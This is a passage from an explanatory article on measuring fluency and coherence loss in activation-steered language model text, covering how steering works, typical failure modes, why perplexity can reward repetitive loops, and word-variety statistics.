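# Measuring fluency and coherence loss in steered language model outputs

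## What steering does to a model's text and what is being measured

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal state while it generates text. The user chooses a strength and a target, such as a topic, a cheerful tone, a persona, or a value like honesty. Weak steering often gets the target into the text without damaging the writing, but strong steering makes sentences repeat, answers drift away from the question, or the text break down into disconnected words. Anyone comparing steering methods or choosing a strength therefore has to measure this damage.

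Researchers mostly measure the loss of fluency and coherence in steered text in four ways. They compute perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model, count repeated words, ask people for ratings, or ask another language model for ratings. These methods can give quite different results for the same text.

### How steering works

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. To compute the probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score for each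 token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Activation steering edits the lists on the way through. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length) and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes away from the target. A common recipe for v is a difference of means. To steer towards safe handling of code, for instance, one runs the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first.

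Steering strengths cannot be compared directly between studies that scale their vectors differently. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), which steers models as they summarise dialogues, news and scientific papers, multiplies the raw difference of means by a number between −5 and 5. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts, scales most of its vectors to length one, then multiplies them by a chosen factor and by the largest activation observed for the concept.

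Steering is usually compared with prompting and fine-tuning. In *AXBENCH*'s prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept in every answer, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request. For fine-tuning, they train the model further on answers that contain the concept, which changes its weights. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning and activation steering with one formula, in which a layer computes Wh + b. Fine-tuning changes the weights W and sometimes b, while steering changes only b, but both shift the layer's output activation. When they scaled up each kind of change, the damage followed much the same curve, so it is not unique to activation steering. Prompting can't be scaled up in this way because it has no strength setting.

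### What damaged text looks like

Repetition is the easiest damage to spot. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods. One of its models, steered towards "carrot", wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" twice. Braun and colleagues steered a small Llama model along a toxicity direction. It produced a long column of "and and and" when steered one way and repeated a single swear word when steered the other.

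Sometimes steered text has no pattern at all. Wu and colleagues asked a model to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive sentiment, and one method produced strings such as "there so not of the. so many days and". The output contained a few cheerful words but no sentences.

Steered text can also stay readable but stop answering the question. On the same request, a different method in *AXBENCH* gave an ordinary explanation at a steering factor of 0.2, without the target concept. At 1.0 it wrote about a meadow full of varied creatures, still roughly on topic. At 1.2 it wrote "like a picnic where every shared moment sparks joy and companionship" and no longer mentioned evolution. Macocco and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a model told to narrate a conflict explained how to skate on roller blades.

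Uniformity shows up only across several outputs, since each text in a bland set may look fine by itself. Macocco and colleagues measured it by turning each text into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the similarity between pairs. In their examples, a sentence about London's population and a story about a rabbit score −0.06, close to unrelated, while a passage on the vitamins in carrots and the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" score 0.43. Some similarity is unavoidable, since texts about carrots resemble each other. But the more a method succeeded at bringing in its concept, the more alike its outputs became, and they attribute part of this to outputs that just repeat the concept.

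Fluent text that contradicts itself is the hardest damage to catch. Braun and colleagues had a model summarise a news story about the airline Finnair, which had denied flying over Ukraine and then had to admit that it did. Without steering, the model summarised this correctly. When steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, it wrote, in passable English throughout, that Finnair did not fly over Ukraine, to the great relief of passengers, then that it has continued to fly there, then that it has decided not to for the time being.

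In that study, invented facts that suited the steering target appeared first, and loops appeared at higher strengths. For each setting, 25 summaries were checked by hand for contradictions of the source article. The smallest Llama model had 4 without steering, 10 when steered towards negative sentiment at strength 1.5, and 9 when steered towards positive. For a larger Llama model, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. These samples are small, but they suggest that a measure tuned to loops will miss damage that begins at lower strengths.

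### Why a large push breaks the text

During training, a model's later layers receive only activations that the earlier layers produced from text. Xu and colleagues assume that these occupy a limited region of the space of possible activations, and that the later layers handle an activation reliably only in or near that region. If so, steering, which moves the activation along a straight line, causes problems once it moves the activation far enough from the region. They did not observe this directly, but the curves they derive from the assumption fit their measurements well.

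*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows formally that, for a random steering vector, the probability that a steered activation equals one that some other prompt would produce is zero. This cannot fully explain why steering damages text, because light steering also produces activations that no prompt would, and the text remains coherent. How far steering moves the activation seems to matter more than whether a prompt could have produced it.

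Loops have a more specific explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which one matrix W turns the activation directly into token scores. The steered scores are Wh + αWv. Only the first term depends on the text so far, and the second outweighs it as α grows. Suppose each unit of strength raises the score of "carrot" by one more than the score of "myth". At a strength of 10, the odds of "carrot" against "myth" are multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, regardless of the preceding text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most target words first gain probability, then peak and fall, while the probability concentrates on the few tokens that the vector favours most. A model left with a few likely tokens at every step will repeat itself. Real models have further layers between the edit and the scores, so this explains the tendency to loop but not every loop.

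### Four qualities that come apart

"Damage" can mean several things, so it helps to separate four qualities of the output. Target effect is how strongly the output shows the intended concept, style or value. Fluency is whether the text is grammatical, natural and free of needless repetition, whatever its content. Coherence is whether the sentences fit together and make sense as a whole. Instruction relevance is whether the output addresses what the user asked.

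A text can fail on any one of these and pass on the rest. Take the request "Describe a sound" with "carrot" as the target, and some invented answers:

| Answer | Target effect | Fluency | Coherence | Instruction relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carrot snaps with a bright, clean crack. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Thunder rolls low across the valley. | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Carrot it snap with crack bright, is clean sound. | pass | fail | pass | pass |
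| The carrot snapped with a loud crack. It made no sound. | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Carrots are a good source of vitamin A. | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The Finnair summary belongs in the fourth row. It is positive, readable and about the right article. *AXBENCH* rates concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, each from 0 to 2. Under its instructions, the judge should disregard coherence with any broader context when rating fluency and consider only topic when rating relevance. A text with a contradiction like the one in the Finnair summary could therefore get full marks on all three.

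Papers also use the word "coherence" for different mixtures of these qualities, so two papers that both report "coherence preserved" may have checked different things. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé use it to mean fluency and measure it by perplexity. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) has a language model rate coherence from 0 to 100, where 0 means the text is not valid language, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the answer shows a clear understanding of the question and contains no hallucinations. This score combines fluency, relevance and some factual accuracy, so readers can't tell from a 50 which of them went wrong. Xu and colleagues use the label "utility" for a combination of coherence, relevance and keeping to the requested format.

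### The unsteered baseline

A steered model's quality score means little without the unsteered model's score for comparison, because unsteered models do not get full marks either. Macocco and colleagues asked an unsteered Qwen model to tell a secret, and it replied that it had none to share, which scores poorly on relevance. Goyal and Daumé define a side effect as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same measure. When Braun and colleagues had a language model rate summaries for faithfulness to the source, summaries steered at strength 1 averaged 0.92 out of 1 and unsteered summaries averaged 0.93, so steering accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.08 shortfall from a perfect score.

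The baseline also shows how large a change is. *VISPA* (2026), a system that steers models towards chosen human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 for its steered text and 13.98 for unsteered text. The paper calls this rise of about 15 per cent minimal, but whether it is depends on how much perplexity varies between runs of the unsteered model.

The effect of steering on the target concept also needs to be compared with a baseline. Macocco and colleagues found that steering had little effect on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The concept appeared barely more often than it did without steering, so fluency stayed near the maximum mainly because the steering had failed.

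Both runs need the same prompts and the same decoding rule so that the difference between them reflects only steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so removes chance, with a run at α = 0 as the control. Most studies instead sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they need many outputs per setting. Macocco and colleagues generated 1,000 outputs for each combination of concept, method and model, with fixed sampling settings.

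A repetition penalty, a decoding option that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, can distort the comparison because it suppresses the loops that steering tends to cause. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use one with every steering method they test to remedy incoherent and repetitive output. Wu and colleagues leave it out because ordinary users do not run models that way, and note that perplexity rises faster with steering when the penalty is on. Either choice is defensible, but comparing a steered run that uses the penalty with a baseline that does not would attribute the penalty's effect to the steering method.

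Text length also affects the scores. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths. Longer texts reuse more words even when they are well written, so a word-variety score would fall for that reason alone. A shared length limit fixes this, but it cuts many texts off mid-sentence and hides any breakdown that starts later. Macocco and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens and found that going to 300 made a negligible difference to their comparisons.

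### Comparing two measures

Papers in this literature often use two statistics to check whether measures agree. One is rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, which ranks the texts by each measure and compares the two orders. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A judge that is stricter than people by a constant amount can still reach 1, but when many scores are tied, there is little order to compare. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), ρ between human and model ratings of fluency was only 0.194 over 296 responses, which the paper attributes largely to people giving 77 per cent of the responses the top score.

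Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, measures how often two raters give the same score beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. A weighted version gives partial credit for scores that are close. Macocco and colleagues' human raters and model judge gave identical fluency scores to 1,004 of 1,188 texts, about 85 per cent, but kappa was 0.62. With half credit for scores one step apart, observed agreement is 0.92, and a kappa of 0.62 then implies chance agreement of about 0.78, which is that high when most texts receive the same score.

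The 0.194 above is item-level agreement, calculated over single responses. Macocco and colleagues also report method-level agreement, calculated as rank correlations over 48 averages, one for each pairing of model and method. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual ratings, so a measure can rank methods well and still be unreliable for any one text.

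## Perplexity of steered text and why it can reward bad writing

Macocco and colleagues point out that many steering studies check the quality of their output only with perplexity and a handful of examples. Perplexity is easy to measure because it needs no raters or written criteria, only one pass of a language model over the text. It catches some damage, since broken text is often hard for that model to predict. But strong steering tends to produce repetitive loops, which are more predictable than any good paragraph and so get better perplexity scores.

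### How to compute it

The language model that does the scoring is known as the scorer. Going from left to right, it assigns each token in the text a probability, given the tokens before it. The loss of a token, or its surprise, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over the T tokens of the text:

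perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here is the calculation for "The cat sat down", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sat | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| down | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.90 and the perplexity is e^1.90, or about 6.7. This means the scorer is about as uncertain as if there were 6.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Steering might change the last word, so that the text becomes "The cat sat carrot". If the scorer gives "carrot" a probability of one in 100,000, that token's loss is 11.5 and the perplexity of the whole text rises to 100.

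### Two measurements with one name

Papers use "perplexity" for two different measurements. The older one tests how well a model predicts a fixed set of human writing. To apply it to steering, researchers compute the model's perplexity on the same text with steering on and with steering off. Lower is better here, because it means the model predicts human writing more accurately. However, the steered model generates no text in this test, so the test can't detect loops, which develop when a model's own output becomes the context for its next token.

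The other measurement tests the text using a fixed scorer. The steered model writes answers, and the scorer computes its perplexity on them. This is what perplexity usually means in steering papers, including *VISPA*. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, call the first measurement validation perplexity and the second generative perplexity. Most of the trouble comes from interpreting generative perplexity as if it behaved like validation perplexity.

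### Choices that move the score

The perplexity of generated text depends on how researchers set up the scoring as well as on the text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers towards human values, as *VISPA* does, but reports a mean perplexity of 2.27 for its unsteered text, about a sixth of *VISPA*'s figure. Even a gap that large between baselines doesn't show which model writes better, because perplexities are comparable only within one setup.

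Researchers must first choose a model to score the text. The spillover study uses the model it steers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with steering switched off. This is convenient but favours the baseline, which is text the scorer itself generated without steering. Steered text will tend to score worse for differing from what that model usually writes, even where the difference is harmless. Macocco and colleagues use a separate model, OLMo2-13B, for every method they compare, because they do not know how each method changes a model's output probabilities and are partly trying to find out. Scoring with steering left on would be worst. If steering has raised the probability of "carrot" to 0.99 at every step, the steered model's perplexity on endless repetition of that word is 1.01. Perplexity is an average per token, and models split text into tokens differently, so scores from different scorers are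 not on the same scale.

The second choice is what to do with the prompt. The spillover study scores the response without the question, so the score cannot reflect relevance. An answer about roller skates gets the same perplexity whatever the user asked. If the scorer has the question as context, an off-topic opening raises perplexity, though usually only in the first few words, because after that the skating text itself makes more skating text likely. A third option is to include the prompt's tokens in the average, which makes the damage look smaller. If steering raises the average loss of a response from 2 nats to 4, the perplexity of the response alone rises from 7.4 to 55. If the average also includes a prompt of equal length with a loss of 3 nats, perplexity rises only from 12 to 33. Comparisons between steering and prompting need particular care, because if the scorer's context includes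 the added instruction to mention carrots, carrots become less surprising in the prompted text than in the steered text.

Perplexity also depends on text length, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Passages under about 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores fell as length grew, becoming fairly stable beyond 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 when joined. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long run of nonsense words in front of a short sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. The compassion steering described earlier lengthened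 answers so much that it could lower perplexity through length alone.

Even the final punctuation mark affects perplexity. When Wang and colleagues removed it from each passage, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. A closing full stop is usually easy to predict, so deleting it probably removes a low-loss token from the average. A length limit that cuts answers off mid-sentence also removes the full stop, and does so more often for methods that produce longer answers.

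The last choice is how to combine the scores of many texts into one number. Two texts with average losses of 2 and 6 nats have perplexities of 7.4 and 403, which average to 205. Averaging the losses first gives 4 nats, or a perplexity of 55. When perplexities are averaged directly, a few very surprising texts can dominate the mean. In Wang and colleagues' data, the mean perplexity was 412 and the standard deviation 3,546, so a small number of passages determined the mean. When they repeated the last token of every passage once, perplexity rose for 70 per cent of the passages, as it should, but the mean fell from 412 to 235 because some of the extreme scores came down. Averaging losses, as Franca and Tong do within each set of samples, avoids most of this problem, and so does reporting the median. Papers often leave out which method they used, though the choice can change a result by a factor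 of about four, as in the example above.

### Why the minimum is a collapsed model

None of these choices removes the main problem, which is that a low perplexity does not mean good text. Franca and Tong show why with a short derivation. Let G(x) be the probability that the model under test, the generator, writes text x, and let R(x) be the probability that the scorer assigns to x. The expected total loss of a generated text is

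Σ G(x) · [−log R(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Adding and subtracting log G(x) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

Σ G(x) · [−log G(x)] + Σ G(x) · log( G(x) / R(x) )

The first part is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its output is and is zero if the generator always writes the same text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generator from the scorer, which measures how much their probabilities differ and is zero if they match. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens per text and raising *e* to the result gives the perplexity.

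Validation perplexity also splits into entropy and divergence, but the entropy is that of the human text, which is the same for every model. Only the divergence can change, so a lower score always means a better fit. For generated text, the entropy is that of the tested model's own output, so it can change too. Perplexity can then fall because the text is closer to what the scorer predicts, or because the model has started to write the same thing every time.

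The expected loss is a weighted average of −log R(x), so it cannot be lower than the smallest value of −log R(x). That value belongs to the single text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability. A generator therefore minimizes the expected loss by producing that text every time.

For example, suppose that only three texts are possible, each one token long, and the scorer assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that matches the scorer exactly has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.03 nats, so its perplexity is 2.8. A generator that writes only the first text has a divergence of 0.69 nats and an entropy of 0, so its perplexity is 2.0, which is a better score than the exact match gets, even though its output has no variety.

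Steering changes both the entropy and the divergence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for their simplified model that strong steering concentrates probability on a few tokens, which lowers the entropy. Steering also pushes the text away from what an unsteered scorer would predict, which raises the divergence. Perplexity rises or falls depending on which change is larger, so it need not track quality. The divergence also penalises text to which the scorer assigns low probability, but not the absence of text that a well-functioning model would have written. If a steered model answers every request with the same few facts about carrots, perplexity does not penalise the missing answers.

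The apparent fix is to subtract the entropy, but researchers cannot measure it. In a sample of 1,024 outputs, nearly every text is unique, whether the model could have produced a few thousand different texts or billions. Franca and Tong substituted a measure of how much the token at each position varies across outputs. This catches a model that always writes the same text, but a generator that writes random words and then copies them scored better under the corrected measure than any trained diffusion model they tested.

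### Incoherent text with a good score

To find out whether this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built four generators from lists of common tokens and phrases, with no training and no language model. They were studying diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Researchers commonly compare these models by perplexity. All the texts were 1,024 tokens long, and Franca and Tong scored them with GPT-2 Large.

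| Source of text | How it works | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | Written by people | 17.1 |
| Periodic-400 | Lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again | 19.6 |
| Mirror-5000 | Draws half a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it | 40.8 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | Strings together random picks from the 5,000 most common five-token phrases | 60.7 |
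| Top-64 | Draws every token at random from the 64 most common | 99.9 |

The output of Periodic-400 begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and", "a". It is meaningless and identical every time, yet its score was close to that of real web pages and better than those of all but one of the trained diffusion models, which ranged from 19.3 to 110.5. On a second collection, of short news texts, a 64-token version scored 29.4, while real news scored 56.9. Other cycle lengths also gave low scores, between 4.73 and 7.14 on the web-page test, far below real text, while the variety of tokens within each output stayed in the range of the trained models.

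Ranking the trained models by perplexity was also unreliable. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity among them but came last on a group of measures that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones.

These generators are not steered models. They show only that gibberish can score close to human text, not how often steered text gets a misleading score. That frequency depends mostly on loops.

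### Why loops score well

Text often repeats phrases for good reasons. Songs have refrains, legal documents reuse clauses, and a news story names the same person many times. A language model trained on such text learns to copy from context. It assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared, and a higher one if the phrase has appeared several times, so text stuck in a loop gets low perplexity.

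A steered model might write an ordinary ten-token sentence with an average loss of 3 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 20. If it then repeats the sentence nine times, the scorer can predict each repeated token from the earlier copies, so each might have a loss of just 0.1 nats. The total loss is then 10 × 3 + 90 × 0.1 = 39 nats over 100 tokens, which gives an average of 0.39 and a perplexity of about 1.5. Because lower perplexity counts as better, the repetitive text scores far better than the single sentence.

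Tests on real text show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage twelve times, and the mean perplexity dropped from 412 to 4.8. Repeating those tokens once lowered the perplexity of about 98 per cent of the passages. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports a similar test with the last four words of each text. Perplexity-based scores improved steadily with more copies when the scorer was a GPT model. They also did so with RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so using a different kind of scorer does not remove the problem.

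Copying probably explains the success of Periodic-400 as well. A text of 1,024 tokens contains one full cycle of 400 tokens and 624 tokens that repeat it. If the loss averaged 7.3 nats per token in the first cycle and 0.2 in the repeats, the perplexity would be 19.6, the score Franca and Tong measured. For Mirror-5000, if the copied half had zero loss, the average loss would be half that of the random part. The random words alone would then have a perplexity of about 1,700, and copying them once would lower it to 40.8.

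Researchers knew about this problem well before activation steering became common. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied how decoding rules affect GPT-2's text. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation overall, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, and always taking the most probable token gave 1.50. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. The beam search output included a news story that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible.

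In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, using steering vectors and several other ways of editing activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B to compute the perplexity of the outputs and to rate their coherence, which they defined as grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. At the highest strengths, every method produced repetition. One output steered towards yoga mentioned a practice session for beginners and then repeated the word "initially". The coherence ratings fell with this kind of damage, but the perplexity scores did not match the ratings, and Bhalla and colleagues chose not to draw any conclusions from perplexity.

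The same model produced both numbers, so a weak scorer cannot explain the mismatch. Llama 3.1 8B could give a loop a low rating when prompted to judge the writing and still assign the loop a high probability. They hypothesised that repetition caused the mismatch but did not isolate its effect. Their outputs were also only 30 tokens long, short enough for the length effect to add a lot of noise, and relevance to the prompt counts towards coherence but hardly affects perplexity. Macocco and colleagues also report that repetition and text length skew perplexity, and found that the ratio of different words to total words tracked judged fluency more closely than perplexity did.

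### Mistakes that the average hides

Repetitive loops lower perplexity, and other faults barely change it because perplexity averages the loss over the whole text. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a strict version of this for a wide class of language models, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model copies a very long string of zeros correctly and with confidence. Changing one digit of the input hardly affects the model's predictions, so if the last digit is a 1, the model still writes a zero there. The correct digit has a large loss, but it is averaged with thousands of small ones. As the string grows, the model's perplexity on the string it gets wrong therefore approaches its perplexity on the string it gets right.

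In an invented example, if 999 digits each have a loss of 0.001 nats and one has a loss of 10 nats, the average loss is 0.011 nats and the perplexity is 1.01, which looks almost perfect. Veličković and colleagues observed the predicted trend in a small model trained only on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

They also show that perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.38. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.999 has a perplexity of 1.41. The more accurate model scores worse because it gives such high probability to its few wrong choices. In one experiment, they trained a model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones and saved copies of it throughout training. On strings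 of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On much longer strings the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate.

This work is about using validation perplexity to choose between models when the right answer is known, and it involves no steering. Its point about confidence also applies to measuring a steered model's perplexity on fixed human text. Steering can make a model more or less confident, which changes the perplexity even if the model still ranks the same tokens first.

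The point about averaging applies to generated text too. The steered Finnair summary contradicts itself, but each of its sentences is ordinary English on the right topic. If the contradiction added 5 nats to a summary of 100 tokens, perplexity would rise by about 5 per cent, which is less than the effect of many harmless rewordings.

### Good prose with a bad score

Perplexity can also penalize good writing, which needs some hard-to-predict words to tell the reader anything new. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row. They suggest that this is a basic feature of communication, because people avoid stating the obvious. Macocco and colleagues note that fluent text in a complex style can also have high perplexity. Steering a model towards the style of a seventeenth-century novelist is therefore likely to raise perplexity when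 it works.

Steering can raise perplexity just by adding vocabulary related to the target. Suppose an unsteered answer of 50 tokens has an average loss of 2 nats and a perplexity of 7.4. Steering replaces five of its words with words about the target, which fit grammatically but have a loss of 8 nats each because nothing in the scorer's context makes them likely. The average loss rises to 2.6 and the perplexity nearly doubles to 13.5, even though the answer contains no errors.

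This makes small increases hard to interpret. *VISPA*'s rise from 13.98 to 16.05 amounts to 0.14 nats per token, or 28 nats in an answer of 200 tokens. Four unexpected words could account for that if each contributed 7 nats more than the word it replaced, but so could slightly clumsier sentences throughout. The spillover study compares a plain version of its method with one that corrects for overlapping values. The corrected version had a higher mean perplexity, 2.60 against 2.48, but also a slightly higher fluency rating from a language model, 4.00 against 3.98 on a scale of 1 to 5. Both differences are small, and the paper treats the two versions as equally fluent. But choosing by perplexity alone would favor the plain version, and the ratings do not support that choice.

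A better comparison for steered text is good text that contains the target, such as the same model's output when prompted for it. If that text also scores 13.5, the target's vocabulary accounts for the increase. If it scores 8, something else is wrong with the steered text.

### When light steering lowers perplexity

In some experiments, a small amount of steering lowers perplexity below the unsteered baseline. Taken at face value, this result means the steered model writes better than the original.

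Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, steered a small model, TinyLlama, towards the style of *Don Quixote*. The method changes the model's token scores rather than its activations. At each step, it adjusts each token's score according to how often that token follows the previous one or two in an English translation of the novel. A strength between 0 and 1 sets the size of the adjustment. Ahmed measured perplexity with unadjusted TinyLlama. The mean fell from 43.4 at strength 0 to 21.1 at 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at 0.8. Ahmed counts the value at 0.1 as an improvement in fluency.

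There are reasons to doubt that. The model always took its most probable token, so its unsteered output should be very predictable to the same model, and the one unsteered text that the paper prints has a perplexity of 1.9. A mean of 43.4 over 20 prompts therefore suggests that a few texts had very high scores. If the figure is a plain average of perplexities and 19 of the texts scored 2, the remaining one would have to score 830. The mean would drop to 21.1 if that one text's score fell to 384. The printed examples also show the usual failure, in which repetitive text gets a good score. At strength 0.4 the model wrote repeatedly about the rain on its narrator's skin and the taste of salt on the narrator's lips, and this text scored 1.4, better than the unsteered story.

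A second case rests on more data. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied guidance, a common way of steering diffusion language models. At each pass the model computes its token scores twice, with the prompt and without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the scores computed with the prompt. The multiple, or weight, plays the role of steering strength. On all seven tasks for which they measured GPT-2 perplexity, the lowest value came at a weight of 0.5, and by a weight of 4 perplexity had grown to between 3.6 and 11.2 times that minimum. Two of the tasks asked for text with a given sentiment and text of a given length:

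| Guidance weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, sentiment task | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 70 | 132 |
| Perplexity, length task | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 675 | 1,364 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that weak guidance makes the text more fluent than no guidance. That may be right, since both tasks also had their highest success rates at a weight of 0.5, so the outputs were better in at least one respect. But guidance can also make a model's choices less varied, and this alone lowers perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues' results give an idea of how much. When GPT-2 sampled tokens from its own probabilities, its text had a perplexity of 22.73. When they used the same model but shifted the probabilities slightly towards the likelier tokens, the perplexity was 10.25.

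In that case the less varied text was probably also better, since 22.73 is well above the 12.38 of human text and the fully random output was often incoherent. A fall in perplexity is more believable as an improvement when the baseline is above human text and the fall brings it closer. It is much less believable when the baseline is already below human text, as it usually will be for a chat model that answers in stock phrases. Neither Ahmed nor Zhou and colleagues report fluency ratings from people or a judge that could show whether their texts improved.

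These U-shaped curves also make perplexity unreliable for setting the steering strength. A rule that accepts any strength that keeps perplexity below the unsteered baseline would allow a guidance weight of 3 on the sentiment task, although perplexity at that weight is more than twice its minimum. Measures that divide the target effect by perplexity have the same weakness, because they reward any fall in perplexity, including falls caused by loops.

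### What perplexity does detect

Perplexity is good at detecting strings of unrelated words. The scorer cannot predict tokens that are unrelated to the ones before them and don't repeat earlier text. At 8 nats per token, perplexity is about 3,000. The disconnected words in *AXBENCH*'s broken example should therefore score badly. Top-64 had the worst score of the four artificial generators, even though it used only the most common tokens in the language. In Ahmed's experiment, steering towards the style of news headlines at high strengths gave perplexities of 25,000 to 27,000, too high for a change of topic or style to explain. A very high perplexity on a text of reasonable length is strong evidence of damage.

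Researchers can also treat a low perplexity as a warning. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) divides the perplexity of generated text by that of human text from a test set and adjusts each model until the ratio is as close to 1 as possible. Researchers could do the equivalent for steering by accepting only scores within a range around the unsteered baseline, with a lower limit to catch loops and an upper limit to catch unrelated words. This is clearly better than treating lower scores as better, because it would reject the loop that scored 1.5 when its first sentence scored 20.

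The band works only if researchers apply it to each text separately. If half of a method's outputs are loops with an average loss of 0.4 nats and the other half are strings of unrelated words with an average loss of 5.6, the overall average is 3 nats, for a perplexity of 20, and the method looks normal although every text is broken. The share of texts outside the band is therefore more informative than the mean. The limits should come from unsteered texts of about the same length, and they must be wide for short texts because the scores of good short texts vary widely. The upper limit should also be high enough to allow for the target's vocabulary.

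Even then, one text can contain both kinds of damage. If a model writes 50 unrelated words at 7 nats each and then loops for 150 tokens at 0.1 nats each, the perplexity is 6.2, which is unremarkable. Periodic-400 passes in the same way. Its score is about 15 per cent above that of real text, the same as the gap between *VISPA*'s steered and unsteered text. A gap of that size cannot show on its own that the writing is intact. *VISPA* also reports how often its text repeats itself or turns into gibberish, so the gap does not make its output suspect.

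Examining each token's loss recovers some of the information lost in averaging. In human writing, easy and hard tokens alternate, whereas in a loop the loss drops close to zero and stays there. A rule that flags any long stretch of near-zero loss would catch Periodic-400 from its second cycle onwards, as well as the text that breaks down first and loops afterwards. It would also flag some legitimate repetition, such as a refrain or a quoted passage. It would miss the Finnair summary and a fluent answer to the wrong question, because their individual words are about as predictable as those in any other text.

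## Repetition and word-variety statistics

Repetitive loops get good perplexity scores because they are easy to predict. Counting repeated words avoids that problem and doesn't require a language model. The simplest such measure, the type-token ratio, correlated at 0.81 with judged fluency in the comparison by Macocco and colleagues. But these counts measure only repetition, which also occurs in good writing and is absent from some broken text.

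### Counting words and word sequences

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The steered sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. If the model writes it five times, the text has 50 words but still six different ones, so the ratio drops to 0.12.

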